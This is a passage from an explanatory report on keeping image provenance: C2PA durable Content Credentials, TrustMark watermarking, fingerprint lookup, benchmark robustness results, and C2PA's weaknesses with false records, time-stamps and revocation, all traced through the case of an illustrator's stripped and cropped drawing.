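A screenshot never has a manifest, so even a platform that obeyed California's law could not preserve one there. A second copy of the manifest can instead be kept online, where people can find it from the picture. In *To Authenticity, and Beyond!*, Collomosse and Parsons (2024) propose doing this with three "pillars": signed metadata, a watermark and a fingerprint. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which Parsons runs at Adobe, calls the combination durable Content Credentials. Collomosse also works at Adobe.

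Each pillar covers a weakness in the others. The metadata holds the full record, and if a website discards it, the watermark leads to the stored copy. Because people can copy a watermark onto another picture, a fingerprint comparison checks that the manifest belongs to the picture being examined. If the watermark is gone, a fingerprint search may still find the manifest, though matching is less exact.

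A watermark lets the browser identify which pictures have a record to look up. A fingerprint search could in principle find the record without a watermark, but Collomosse and Parsons object that the browser would then have to send a query about every picture without metadata. This would be a lot of work for the search service and would also reveal to it what people were looking at.

The artist has to accept that her record will be on somebody's server. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* advises photojournalists who put privacy first to store nothing remotely and instead keep the manifest attached to the file by controlling every step between camera and publisher.

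### From a stripped copy to a manifest

When the artist exports her illustration, her drawing program first writes a watermark containing a random identifier into the pixels. It then computes a fingerprint of the watermarked picture. This order matters: Kazempourradi and colleagues found that adding a watermark changed one standard fingerprint so much that 62% of images no longer matched their own originals. The program puts both values into the manifest as soft binding assertions:

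```
Added to MANIFEST A before signing

  soft binding 1   com.adobe.trustmark.P   1001 0011 0110 ...
  soft binding 2   com.adobe.icn.dense     fingerprint of the whole drawing
```

Each assertion records the method and the value it produced. The program signs the manifest, embeds one copy in the file and sends another to a manifest repository.

If somebody reposts the whole drawing on a site that strips the manifest, a viewer's browser extension can decode the watermark and send the identifier to the repository through the Soft Binding Resolution API, a set of web requests that C2PA has standardised. If there is no watermark, the extension can send the picture instead, and the repository searches by fingerprint. The reply lists up to ten candidate manifests by default. Each entry has an identifier and may also include a similarity score from 0 to 100 and the address of another repository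 that holds the manifest.

The extension fetches a candidate record and compares the fingerprint in it with one computed from the stranger's copy. This catches copied or wrongly decoded watermarks. The extension then checks the signature and shows the artist's name.

The same lookup can reveal that a manifest has been replaced. If a thief signs a new manifest but leaves the watermark alone, the extension can retrieve the artist's record and show it beside the thief's. If he also replaces the watermark and registers his own record, the lookup returns that record instead. C2PA points out that the viewer can see who signed the record. That helps someone who already knows whose picture it is, but not a stranger trying to find out.

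Publishers could use the system internally too. In one of C2PA's scenarios, a company watermarks a freelancer's picture on arrival and stores the manifest in its own repository. Older software later in production strips the file's metadata. Newer software at the end reads the watermark, retrieves the manifest and lists it as an ingredient of the published version. This would repair the kind of metadata loss that IPTC found at many news sites, even if some programs still didn't support Content Credentials.

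### TrustMark: writing 100 bits into a picture

The watermark in the example is TrustMark, which Adobe developed with the University of Surrey and released as open source. One neural network, the encoder, writes 100 bits into a picture, and another, the decoder, reads them back. Bui, Agarwal and Collomosse (2023) trained the two networks together.

In each round, the encoder received a picture of 256 by 256 pixels and a random string of bits, and produced a slightly altered picture. A damage simulator applied random flips, crops and resizing, plus two of 15 other kinds of damage, such as JPEG compression, blur or a colour shift. The decoder tried to read the bits from the damaged picture. The training software then adjusted both networks to reduce this total:

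```
total penalty = α × (loss of picture quality) + (errors in the recovered bits)
```

The quality penalty combines four measures, one of which comes from a third network that classifies pictures as marked or unmarked. The penalty is multiplied by a weight, α, and added to the total. α started at 0.05, so that the decoder could learn to find the signal, and rose during training to 27.5 for the version that favoured quality.

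To mark the 2,000-pixel illustration, the software shrinks a copy to 256 by 256 pixels, runs the encoder on it and isolates the faint pattern the encoder added. It then enlarges this pattern nearly eightfold and adds it to the full-size drawing. Each point of the pattern covers about 61 of the drawing's pixels, so rescaling that would destroy the toy watermark does much less damage to this one.

The identifier can't use all 100 bits, because the decoder will misread some of them. Adobe's *trustmark 0.2.2*, a published version of the code, offers four ways to divide them:

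| Mode | Identifier bits | Error-correction bits | Version bits | Wrong bits it can correct | Possible identifiers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BCH_SUPER | 40 | 56 | 4 | 8 | 1.1 trillion |
| BCH_5 | 61 | 35 | 4 | 5 | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| BCH_4 | 68 | 28 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 × 10²⁰ |
| BCH_3 | 75 | 21 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 × 10²² |

The decoder uses the version bits to determine which mode to use. In the 61-bit mode, the encoder calculates 35 extra bits from the identifier using a BCH code, a standard method of error correction. Any two valid combinations of identifier and extra bits differ in at least 11 places, so a reading with up to five mistakes is still closest to the right combination, and the decoder can restore it. With more mistakes, the decoder normally reports that the watermark is corrupt. Correcting each additional mistake requires seven more extra bits.

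Because the identifiers are random, two pictures could get the same one. If a billion pictures had 61-bit identifiers, there would be about a one in five chance that at least two would share an identifier. In the 40-bit mode, there would be roughly 455,000 matching pairs, and the software would depend on the fingerprint check to tell them apart.

In the 2023 tests, the version of TrustMark that favoured image quality recovered 95% or 96% of the bits after simulated damage, depending on the set of pictures. Random guessing would get 50%. An older system, StegaStamp, got 70% to 72%. Another, RoSteALS, got 93% or 94%, but altered the pictures much more. It scored 28 to 34 decibels on a standard measure of closeness to the original, against 42 to 45 for TrustMark. According to Collomosse and Parsons, artists typically reject anything below 40. TrustMark may have had an advantage, since its developers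 chose the kinds of damage for both training and testing. In a second test with a different set of damage, StegaStamp rose to 88%, while TrustMark stayed at 95%.

These figures are averages over bits, so they don't show how many identifiers the decoder recovered. An accuracy of 96% means about four wrong bits in 100, and the 61-bit mode can correct up to five. If the errors were independent, about one picture in five would have more than five wrong bits, and the lookup would fail. But accuracy varied between pictures about five times more than independent errors would explain, so probably most copies decoded almost perfectly and a minority were unreadable.

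TrustMark would probably fail on the captioned crop. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *TrustMark FAQ* puts the tolerance for cropping at around 20% of the picture's area, and the second person cut off 51%, though the initiative's general introduction to durable credentials says the best watermarks can be "impervious" to cropping. TrustMark is more likely to work on a screenshot of the whole drawing, since Adobe trained it with such copies in mind.

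TrustMark also has several variants, and a decoder for one can't read another. Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API*, a guide for developers, specifies variant P for the company's Content Authenticity service. P is the least visible variant but is less robust to severe damage. An artist might prefer a slightly more visible mark that was more likely to lead back to her.

Anyone can read, write or remove a TrustMark. Adobe supplies the removal tool because editing programs must erase an old identifier before adding a new one. Collomosse and Parsons argue that secrecy wouldn't work, since every browser has to read the mark. Young and colleagues are more worried about public detectors, because an attacker can keep changing a picture and testing it until the watermark disappears. They want safeguards such as multiple watermarks or separate keys before companies open their detectors to the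 public.

### Fingerprints and edited pictures

Adobe's fingerprint comes from a neural network trained on groups of pictures. For each picture, the training software makes a copy with the kind of damage websites cause, such as resizing or compression. It then scores the picture's similarity to its copy and to the other pictures in the group, and divides the copy's score by the total. If the illustration scores 8 with its copy and a combined 2 with the other pictures, the result is 0.8, and training pushes it towards 1.

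A second part of the training instead teaches the network to give different fingerprints to the illustration and to versions whose edits change what it shows. Collomosse and Parsons want this so that an altered picture does not inherit the original's credentials. That is sensible for a doctored news photograph but bad for crediting an illustrator. The second person's caption changes her drawing, so the better the network gets at separating such edits from the original, the less likely it is to lead from the captioned crop to her name.

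The final check has the same difficulty. Even if the watermark survived the crop, the software would have to distinguish the artist's drawing with a caption from a different picture with her watermark copied onto it. A strict comparison would reject both, and a loose one might accept both. A person could usually tell them apart by looking at the thumbnail in the manifest, so it would help if the software showed doubtful matches.

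Another approach is to find the original first and then show what has changed. Two research systems, Deep Image Comparator and SImProv, work this way, according to Kazempourradi and colleagues. Given the captioned crop, such a system should return the artist's drawing and mark the area the caption covers. The stranger would get the artist's name and a warning that somebody had altered the picture.

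Adobe now also uses the comparator to reduce false matches. A fast search produces a shortlist of similar fingerprints, and the comparator checks each candidate against the query. Collomosse and Parsons found this second stage essential for excluding false matches at scale, but give no error rate for it.

Outsiders can't easily supply one, because the developers have not released the code for either system. Kazempourradi and colleagues built a comparison from open tools. Their software finds distinctive points that appear in both pictures, uses them to line up the copy with the original, and maps the remaining differences. Compression causes small differences everywhere, so the researchers set the threshold to mark only 1% of the pixels in unedited copies.

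Young and colleagues consider fingerprint lookup expensive to scale and unable to give high-confidence results, though useful to investigators who examine pictures by hand. They suggest that the makers of public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results. If websites followed this advice, a fingerprint search might find the right artist for a picture that had lost its watermark, but the stranger would not see her name.

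### ISCC, an open standard

A fingerprint is only useful to someone who can compute it the same way the registry does. The published standard ISO 24138 specifies how to compute the International Standard Content Code (ISCC) for text, images, audio and video, and the licence for the ISCC software permits commercial use. Anyone can compute a picture's code and compare it with codes from other people's registries without asking the company that designed the method.

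For an image, ISCC software trims any plain border, converts the picture to greyscale and shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels. It then breaks the picture down into wave-like patterns of light and dark, and turns the broad patterns into a short code, 64 bits long by default. A substantial crop changes the code, as it does with Ofcom's 25-bit code. ISCC is much simpler than Adobe's fingerprint, and anyone can inspect how it works. An artist still needs a registry that stores her image's code with her name, and the standard does not include one.

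### Who runs the repositories

C2PA keeps a list of approved methods for soft bindings. In September 2026 it had 53 entries, 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints, according to Kazempourradi and colleagues. They count ISCC as the only open fingerprint standard on the list that covers several media. The other fingerprints were proprietary, apart from one that was a cryptographic hash and so would not match even a resized copy.

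C2PA's *Soft Binding Algorithm List* requires a complete entry, working links, and a submission from someone who represents the technology. It does not require a robustness test or a false-match rate, so approval does not guarantee that a method works well. C2PA can, however, remove malicious or non-conforming methods.

An entry in C2PA's list may include the address of a lookup service. On 4 November 2026, only six of the first 44 entries had one, and those six came from three companies. Trufo and AIWatermark offered lookups for images. The third, DeepMark, had a demonstration service for audio that signed its records with test certificates. The entries for Adobe, Digimarc and ISCC had no address.

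Adobe runs a lookup service for developers. According to Adobe's guide, they upload the picture with its TrustMark identifier and an API key, which identifies the program making the request. The service returns the manifest's address, which anyone can open on Adobe's Inspect page. The guide does not specify whether someone can upload a stripped picture to that page to find its manifest. Trufo's and AIWatermark's lookup addresses are also for software, so an ordinary person needs an app, website or browser extension that queries them.

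That software would also need a way to determine which watermark to look for. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using TrustMark with C2PA* describes one solution, in which TrustMark carries the number of another method on the approved list. Digimarc's watermark is number 1, so a browser that found a 1 in a TrustMark would run Digimarc's decoder as well. Adobe and Digimarc have demonstrated a single browser extension that reads both companies' watermarks and fetches the credentials, according to the Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials*. With such an extension, the stranger wouldn't need to know about any of this, but the extension would have to support whichever company's watermark the artist had used.

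The browser then has to find the right repository. Collomosse and Parsons think it's impractical for one repository to hold records for all the world's images, so they built a directory on Polygon, a blockchain with low fees. Each entry connects a watermark identifier to a manifest and the address of the repository that stores it. They put the cost at less than a tenth of a cent per entry. Registering the 1.8 billion photos people uploaded each day in 2016 would therefore cost up to $1.8 million a day.

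C2PA has since adopted a similar directory as an optional part of its lookup system. It suits watermarks, because a successful decoder recovers the exact number the artist registered. It is much less useful for fingerprints, because a damaged copy usually gives a slightly different value, which the directory doesn't list. Someone still has to search each repository for similar values.

Mediachain wanted more than a shared directory, so it let outsiders copy its records and build their own search index, even though the company ran the ledger itself. C2PA's interface lets software look up a particular picture or manifest in a repository, but has no request for copying the whole collection. If the only repository with the artist's manifest closes, her watermark will still be in every good copy of the drawing and the blockchain will still list the repository's address, but the manifest will no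 longer be available there.

More repositories could hold copies of her manifest, and the directory allows several addresses for each identifier. But somebody would have to pay for them, and every copy would make it harder for her to withdraw the record. An artist who works under a pseudonym might prefer one company that can delete her record over an open index that anyone can keep a copy of. Young and colleagues call for more research on whether the stores should be centralised or decentralised.

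## How watermarks and fingerprints survive crops, screenshots and resharing

A manifest in a repository helps someone who finds a copy of the image only if software can still read the copy's watermark or recognise its fingerprint. Developers usually test this themselves, on images and alterations they choose, as Adobe did for TrustMark. In October 2026 Kazempourradi and colleagues published a benchmark that tested many systems against the same alterations. All three researchers work for Original Pictures Technologies, which develops provenance software but did not make any of the systems in the benchmark and has no commercial relationship with their makers.

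The watermark tests covered 25 combinations of watermark and strength on 85 images from standard photographic test sets. The researchers hid a random message in each image, altered the image in 14 ways, and tried to read the message back. The fingerprint tests covered 21 methods and used a registry of 98,985 images. The researchers made 35 altered versions of each of 2,000 registered images and searched the registry for the originals. They also searched for altered versions of images that were not in the registry, where any match would be false.

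The registry held product photographs from online marketplaces, not art. A pencil sketch on white paper may give results similar to those for a photo of a shoe on a white background, but a painting that fills its frame may not. The benchmark also had to leave out Adobe's unreleased fingerprint, so it tested only one of Adobe's two soft bindings, TrustMark.

### Cropping

Keeping 70% of an image's width and height leaves 49% of the picture. The captioned crop of the artist's illustration kept the same share, but the benchmark's crops were centred and had no caption.

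| Method | Kind | Share of each side kept | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|
| PDQ | fingerprint | 70% | original ranked first for 0% of queries |
| ISCC | fingerprint | 70% | original ranked first for 12% |
| DINOv2-S | fingerprint | 70% | original ranked first for 91% |
| SSCD | fingerprint | 70% | original ranked first for 98% |
| TrustMark | watermark | 70% | 59.8% of bits correct |
| TrustMark | watermark | 50% | 51.0% of bits correct |
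| PixelSeal, strength 0.15 | watermark | 50% | 82.6% of bits correct |
| WAM | watermark | 50% | 96.4% of bits correct |

Like Ofcom's 25-bit code, ISCC and Meta's perceptual hash PDQ fail on the crop because they describe how light and dark are laid out across the whole frame. Rotating the picture by 15 degrees also reduced PDQ to 0%. The output of DINOv2-S, a general-purpose neural network, depends mostly on what is in a picture, which a crop often changes less than it changes the layout. SSCD was trained specifically to recognise copies, including heavily altered ones.

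The watermark figures measure the share of hidden bits the decoder read correctly, and guessing would get 50%. TrustMark's decoder is designed to read the whole pattern, but a crop cuts off part of it and enlarges the rest. At 59.8% accuracy, about 40 of the 100 bits are wrong, and the 61-bit mode can correct only five errors. The stranger with the captioned crop would almost certainly not recover the artist's identifier.

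TrustMark was very reliable on milder damage. Its Q variant recovered the complete identifier in 85.2% of the tests across all 14 alterations, about what it would score if it always failed on the two larger crops and always succeeded on the other 12. That pattern would fit the Content Authenticity Initiative's estimate that TrustMark tolerates the loss of around 20% of a picture's area, since the benchmark's mildest crop removed 19%.

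WAM (the Watermark Anything Model) does better on crops because its decoder finds the watermarked pixels and reads the message from those, without needing the full frame. The tradeoff is a short message of 32 bits, which allows only 4.3 billion identifiers. If a registry assigned them at random to a billion pictures, about one picture in five would share its identifier with another. At double strength, WAM recovered the whole message in 96.4% of the tests, the best result of any configuration, but it scored 39.4 decibels for closeness to the original, just under the 40 that artists typically insist on.

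PixelSeal, also from Meta, had the best overall balance of quality, robustness and speed in the benchmark, but reading most of its bits correctly may not be enough to look up an image. Its 256-bit message has no error correction. After ordinary JPEG compression at quality 75, the decoder read 98.8% of the bits correctly, but it got all 256 right for only 31.8% of the images. Someone who already knows which identifier to expect can still confirm it by counting the matching bits, and every image passed this check. For someone who doesn't, the repository would have to search for the registered identifier closest to the damaged one, whereas C2PA's optional directory looks up exact numbers.

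### When the right match scores too low

Because even an unregistered picture has a closest match, a service that shows an artist's name automatically needs a threshold, a minimum similarity below which it reports nothing. Kazempourradi and colleagues set each method's threshold to allow one false match in ten million comparisons. They counted a picture as detected only if the original both ranked first and passed the threshold. These are the averages over all the altered copies:

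| Fingerprint | Original ranked first | Detected at the strict threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| ISC21 winner | 91.9% | 75.5% |
| SSCD | 92.9% | 71.2% |
| DINOv2-S | 87.7% | 61.2% |
| PDQ | 57.9% | 49.5% |
| ISCC (64 bits) | 55.8% | 42.7% |

SSCD and the winner of ISC21, a 2021 copy-detection contest, were both trained on data licensed only for non-commercial use, so Kazempourradi and colleagues advise against using the released version of either in a product. The best method without this problem was the larger version of DINOv2, which detected 65.0%.

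With DINOv2-S, about a quarter of the copies had the right original at the top of the list, but its score was too low for the service to show it. The service could recover many of these by showing a few doubtful candidates and letting the stranger compare the pictures. That would work much better for someone with a minute to spare who wants to credit an illustrator than for a browser that checks every image on a page.

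A caption can have the same effect. In a separate test, the researchers altered between 1% and 25% of the area of registered images, for example by pasting in part of another photograph or covering a patch with a text label. SSCD still ranked the original first for 97.9% of the 6,000 edited images. But only 33% scored above the threshold when the edit covered 25% of the image, compared with 99% when it covered 1%. This test used a somewhat looser threshold, which allowed a false match for 1% of unregistered queries.

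The benchmark gave every alteration equal weight, so its averages depend on which alterations it included. These ranged from mild JPEG compression, which nearly every fingerprint survived, to 90-degree rotations and large emoji. People online probably recompress pictures far more often than they rotate them, so DINOv2-S's 61% detection rate does not mean it would find 61% of the copies in circulation.

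### Screenshots and overlays

Screenshots were the hardest alteration in the benchmark. The best fingerprint, the ISC21 winner, ranked the original first for 18% of them. The best method suitable for a commercial product did so for 4%, and the perceptual hashes for none. For images pasted at half size onto another photograph, the figures were 58%, 21% and none.

The benchmark's screenshots place the picture inside a template of a screen, so it fills only part of the frame. A fingerprint of this kind describes the whole frame, mixing the picture with the buttons, text and profile photos around it. On a phone with a screen of 1,080 by 2,340 pixels, a square picture that fills the width takes up 46% of the screenshot. In the screenshot of a Facebook post that Char Mullin's friend sent her, the picture would also have filled only part of the frame.

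In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) got a much better result for what they also called a screenshot. They added a PixelSeal watermark to 500 AI-generated images, shrank each image to 75% of its size, compressed it at JPEG quality 70 and enlarged it again. The decoder read at least 90.6% of the bits correctly in every image, and at least 90.2% when the images were lightly cropped instead. However, the test screenshots had no interface around the picture, and a checker who already knew the message needed only 75% of the bits to be correct.

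The third person's screenshot of the illustration could resemble either test, depending on how much of the screen the picture filled. The stranger can crop away the app's buttons and text before searching, which leaves essentially a resized copy, and nearly all the methods handled resizing well. ISCC trims plain borders automatically, and it ranked the original first every time in the benchmark's border test, while other hashes failed. But trimming the screenshot can't restore the parts of the drawing that the second person cut off.

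### Using a watermark and a fingerprint together

Collomosse and Parsons expected watermarks and fingerprints to make up for each other's failures, and Kazempourradi and colleagues tested this by adding TrustMark to the registered images before altering them. TrustMark recovered the identifier from 62% of the altered copies, DINOv2-S detected 61%, and at least one of them succeeded on 69%. If their failures had been unrelated, at least one would have succeeded on about 85%, but they mostly failed on the same copies, including large crops, screenshots, overlays and rotations of 15 degrees or more.

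TrustMark was more robust than DINOv2-S to added noise, text, emoji, changes of perspective and a simulated photo of a screen. DINOv2-S was more robust to meme layouts, added borders, slight rotations and skewing, which disrupt TrustMark's decoder by shifting the picture within the frame. A system that used the ISC21 winner in place of DINOv2-S would reach 78%, but that fingerprint alone reaches 76%.

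DINOv2-S ranked the original first for 91% of the 70% crops, but it failed on large crops in the combined test because that test used the strict threshold. Ranking the original first still counted as a failure if the original's score was below that threshold.

Watermarks can also interfere with fingerprints. The watermark that moved 62% of images past ISCC's matching threshold moved 17.7% past SSCD's, 5.7% past DINOv2-S's and 0.3% past PDQ's. ISCC is probably affected most because of the trimming that helps it handle borders. On a white background, a faint watermark can change which pixels count as plain border, so the software trims the picture differently and computes a different code. Line drawings on white paper could well have the same problem.

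The artist's drawing program avoids most of this damage by computing the fingerprint after adding the watermark. When the benchmark's registry instead stored fingerprints of the unmarked originals, ISCC's detection of altered copies fell from 47% to 19%. An artist who registered her drawing years ago and then adds a watermark to a new upload would need to register it again.

Some fingerprints fail even when the image hasn't been edited. The researchers computed fingerprints for the same 200 files on two computers with different processors. PDQ and ISCC produced the same fingerprints on both, but an older method called Marr–Hildreth produced different ones for 89% of the files. For 23 files, the two fingerprints differed too much to count as a match.

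### How often a lookup names the wrong artist

If a registry has N images and each comparison has a probability p of a false match, looking up an unregistered picture returns N × p false matches on average. With the benchmark's 98,985 images and a p of one in ten million, that is about one false match per hundred lookups. With ten million images, it is one per lookup.

If false matches average one per lookup and fall at random, about 63% of lookups would have at least one. If they cluster, as they would when a registry has 50 versions of one design, fewer lookups would return false matches, but those that did would return many.

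At ten million images, p would have to be one in a billion to get back to one false match per hundred lookups. The benchmark was too small to test this. It used about 2.7 billion comparisons to set each threshold, so a method with that error rate would produce only two or three false matches, and the researchers required at least five to report a result. They could test an error rate of one in a hundred million. Tightening the threshold that far reduced DINOv2-S's detection rate from 61.2% to 57.1%, and SSCD's from 71.2% to 69.7%. The default ISCC code had no usable threshold because unrelated images had identical codes too often.

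At the looser setting of one in ten million, DINOv2-S wrongly matched 180 of the 26,820 copies of unregistered images set aside for checking, or 0.67%. The harm this does depends on what share of the pictures people look up are registered. If people looked up 1,000 altered pictures and 100 were registered, DINOv2-S would find about 61 of the right records and return about six wrong ones for the other 900, so roughly one answer in eleven would credit the wrong artist. If only ten were registered, it would return about six right answers and nearly seven wrong ones. These estimates leave out any registered pictures that match somebody else's record. About half a percent of news photographs carry manifests, so a low share is the more realistic assumption for now, and covering even that share would require a registry much larger than the benchmark's.

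TrustMark's watermark decoder reported a watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the variant. The researchers ran the decoder on four versions of each image and counted the image if any version gave a false detection. The rate for single readings was 2.1% to 4.4%.

The decoder reads 100 bits from any picture, and these are close to random if the picture has no watermark. Error correction accepts any reading close enough to a valid combination, so an unmarked picture can pass as watermarked. By a count of the possible readings, about one random reading in 530 would pass in the 61-bit mode, but about one in 14 would pass in the 75-bit mode, which has fewer check bits. The decoder chooses the mode from the version bits, which are just as random in an unmarked picture, so it may often use a mode that accepts too many random readings.

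The software can avoid these errors by comparing the 100 bits with the identifier expected from a particular manifest. If at least 74 bits must agree, random bits should pass less than once in a million attempts, and no unmarked image passed in the benchmark.

A picture in which TrustMark detects a watermark by accident has no manifest at first, but the software can look for one by sending the decoded identifier to the repository. Even with a billion registered pictures, the chance that a random 61-bit identifier belongs to one of them is about one in 2.3 billion. If a manifest comes back, the software can then compare the bits. An accidental detection should therefore hardly ever credit the wrong artist, as long as the software looks up the identifier before announcing that it has found a watermark. This doesn't protect against a watermark that somebody has deliberately copied from another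 picture.

### Near-copies in the registry

The contents of the registry had the largest effect in the fingerprint tests. Sellers reuse designs, so the product catalogue contained the same artwork on cases for different phones and the same ring with different stones. The researchers removed 6,015 near-copies from the registry and 486 from the images they used to measure false matches. When they put them back and set the threshold to allow false matches for 1% of unregistered queries, detection fell to between 17% and 24% for the methods that still had a usable threshold. SSCD's detection rate fell from 72.5% to 23.6%, and DINOv2-S's from 62.5% to 19.4%.

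The same fingerprints can tolerate less damage when a service must also distinguish between edited versions of an image. Suppose a damaged copy of an illustration scores 0.7 for similarity to its original, and unrelated pictures never score above 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 matches the copy and excludes the unrelated pictures. Now suppose the registry also contains someone else's recoloured version, which scores 0.9 against the original. If the service must treat the two as separate works, it has to raise the threshold above 0.9, and the damaged copy no longer counts as a match.

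This result is probably too pessimistic for crediting artists, because an illustrator may post a sketch, a coloured version and a print of the same drawing, and a match to any of them leads to her name. Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend grouping the variants of a design under one entry if the purpose is to recognise the artwork, which would avoid most of the loss. Grouping is riskier when the variants come from different people. A fan's tracing and the original drawing may look almost identical, so the registry would need other evidence to decide whose name to show.

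Separate photographs of the same product caused fewer problems. The researchers looked up 946 other photographs of registered products, and even the worst method wrongly matched only 0.7% of them to the registered photo. Two photographers side by side at a press conference would probably take more similar pictures, so the risk of a false match could be higher.

The benchmark also tested whether a second, more careful comparison, like the one Adobe uses, would catch the remaining errors. It used SIFT, an open method, and counted how many distinctive points in the two pictures lined up. Requiring 12 matching points reduced DINOv2-S's false matches from 180 to 104 and lowered its detection rate by less than one percentage point. Removing every false match from the images used for setting the threshold required 278 points, and DINOv2-S then detected only 20.6% of the altered copies. Near-copies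 contain the same shapes in the same places, so lining up the shapes can't tell them apart.

### Repeated sharing

A popular picture may pass through several sites, phones and screenshots, and damage from some of these steps adds up faster than from others. JPEG compression splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off fine detail in each. Saving the file again at the same setting does little further harm, because that detail is already rounded off. But if someone crops or resizes the picture in between, the blocks fall in different places and the next save rounds off more detail.

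If three people in turn each crop an image to 90% of its width and height, the last copy has 73% of each side and 53% of the area. TrustMark survives the first of these crops, but the third leaves a picture only slightly larger than the 70% crop it did not survive.

Kazempourradi and colleagues simulated one social-media chain by shrinking the picture, compressing it at JPEG quality 70 and cropping it to 90% of each side. They do not list this chain among the alterations that defeated both TrustMark and DINOv2-S, but it represents sharing a picture only once, on one site. *Image Watermarking With Memory Across Reissuance* (2026) includes a test with two rounds of JPEG compression, which is closer to repeated sharing but still much less than a picture can go through over several years.

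Tests on real platforms give mixed results. *Stego Battlefield* (2026) describes uploading images with hidden messages to three social networks and downloading them again. The messages survived on X and Instagram, which added no further compression in this test. Facebook compressed the images more, and the messages could not be recovered. Steganographic messages like these are designed mainly to stay secret, so a watermark built to survive damage should do better. *SpecGuard* (2025), which introduces a watermark of that name, reports that about 99% of the bits survived sharing on all three networks. This is encouraging, but the result comes from the watermark's developers, and a platform can change its compression at any time.

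Few published tests seem to send the same picture through several real platforms in a row, or through many rounds of compression, and the results above can't just be multiplied together. If 95% of copies could still be traced after one upload, and each upload were an independent risk, about 60% could be traced after ten. The true figure could be much higher, because a copy that is still traceable after one round of compression may easily remain so after another like it, or lower, because each site starts with a picture that is already damaged. Helen Green's GIF has been circulating since 2015, and no test comes close to reproducing what has happened to its copies.

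### Editing with AI

AI editing can destroy a watermark even when the picture still looks much the same. Ordinary editing software changes the existing pixels, but many AI editors generate a new picture, using the old one and the user's instruction as a guide. This process may not reproduce a pattern that is too faint to see.

*Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three watermarks, including TrustMark, with the image editor FLUX.1 Kontext. The watermarks remained detectable in 16% to 75% of the edited images. They survived least often when the instruction replaced the whole scene, such as turning a church into a gothic cathedral, and more often when it changed the lighting or added a butterfly. With an older editor, DiffusionCLIP, they remained detectable in at least 95% of the edited images.

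Even these figures overstate how often a stranger could find the artist. The researchers counted a TrustMark as detected if 63 of its 100 bits matched a message they already knew. After the FLUX edits, TrustMark's average accuracy was between 58% and 76% across the sets of images, but the 61-bit mode needs at least 95 correct bits to recover an identifier. Many of the images counted as successes would have kept enough signal to confirm a suspected source, but not enough to find an unknown one.

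Improving the decoder doesn't seem to solve the problem. Wu and colleagues retrained two of the decoders on edited images, using up to 3,200 examples, and detection hardly changed. A result from information theory explains the limit. If a message has B random bits and the edited picture retains only I bits of information about it, any decoder will fail to recover the whole message with probability at least 1 − (I + 1)/B. For a 100-bit message with 20 bits of information left, the probability of failure is at least 79%.

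Fingerprints might do better, because they depend on visible features that an editor often preserves. The benchmark doesn't show whether they do, because some of its alterations used AI to fill in part of a picture, but none redrew the whole image.

Wu and colleagues had more success changing the editor. They retrained FLUX.1 Kontext with a penalty for losing the watermark, and detection rose to between 97.8% and 100%. The retrained editor also preserved messages it had not seen in training, and rarely produced a watermark where there had been none. But the company that runs the editor has to choose to retrain it, and the researchers trained a separate version for each watermark. The edited pictures were usually very close to the original editor's. The largest differences came with TrustMark on general photos, where the retrained editor softened fine textures such as rain streaks and brush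 strokes.

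## False and contradictory provenance records

A lookup can match an image to the right record and still name the wrong artist, because the record may be false. A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key made certain statements about a particular file. In a paper answering its critics, C2PA (2025) accepts that Content Credentials do not establish whether those statements are true.

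### A copied illustration with a valid record

Suppose a thief saves the artist's square illustration from a site that stripped her manifest, then signs his copy with ordinary C2PA software and links his own social media account. A checking site might show something like this:

```
Signed by      drawing program (trusted), 20 March
Name           the thief's name and linked account (verified)
AI use         none recorded
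History        one earlier file, with no credentials
File check     passed; unchanged since signing
```

Every line in the thief's provenance record can be accurate. The program did sign the file on 20 March, the thief does control the account, and nobody has changed the picture since. The record doesn't include a claim that he drew it, but a reader looking for the artist will find a name there and probably assume it is the artist's. Plagiarised NFTs mislead buyers in much the same way.

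The only clue to the theft is the list of actions that every manifest must include. Software that records actions accurately will show that the thief opened an existing picture instead of starting with a blank canvas. But many artists' own records look the same, because the artists draw in a program without C2PA support and add credentials to the finished image. C2PA's paper accepts gaps like this because people can still trust a file based on its latest signer. That is reasonable when the latest signer is a newspaper the reader knows, but here the gap leaves out the artist and the latest signer is the thief's software.

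Many people will see the record only if they go looking for it. In Google Messages on Android, they have to press and hold a picture, tap Info and find "How this was made" (Sood, 2026, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*).

The artist's record is dated 3 March, 17 days before the thief's. Anyone with both records would have good reason to believe her if the dates were reliable.

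### Dates, revoked certificates and unprotected data

In April 2026, Enis Golaszewski of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and ten colleagues, including one at the US National Security Agency, published *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, which examines this and other questions. They call it the first comprehensive, independent security analysis of C2PA. Part of the work used formal methods, which use mathematical logic to work out what each party in an exchange can safely conclude.

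According to the researchers, C2PA makes only two security claims, that a checking tool should detect tampering with the record and that it should detect changes to the protected parts of the file. They added three goals they consider essential: the signing software and the checking tool should agree on the date, different tools should agree on the verdict, and any change to the file should be detectable. They concluded that C2PA fails all five.

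Someone can replace a record's time-stamp because nothing in the signed data refers to it. The researchers altered the date on a signed image, and checking tools displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original. An honest time-stamping authority issues only the current time, so a replacement should only make a record look newer. This could still hurt the artist, since her record could appear to come from after 20 March. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest putting a dated statement inside the signed part of the record.

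Some records also expire. One image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, although the file had not changed. Time-stamps are supposed to prevent this. Expiry matters because US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, and an illustration can circulate for much longer.

The most serious finding concerns revocation, when a certificate authority cancels a certificate because someone has stolen or misused its key. For privacy reasons, C2PA makes it optional for checking tools to look for revoked certificates. A tool that does look has to ask an online service about the particular certificate, which can reveal what the user is checking. C2PA forbids tools from downloading a list of revoked certificates and searching it locally, although the researchers argue that this would protect privacy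 better.

Someone with a stolen key can sign any statement about any picture, and a tool that ignores revocation will accept it. This weakness is much of the reason for the verdict that C2PA fails every goal. If the key is safe, changing the artist's name in a signed assertion still breaks the signature.

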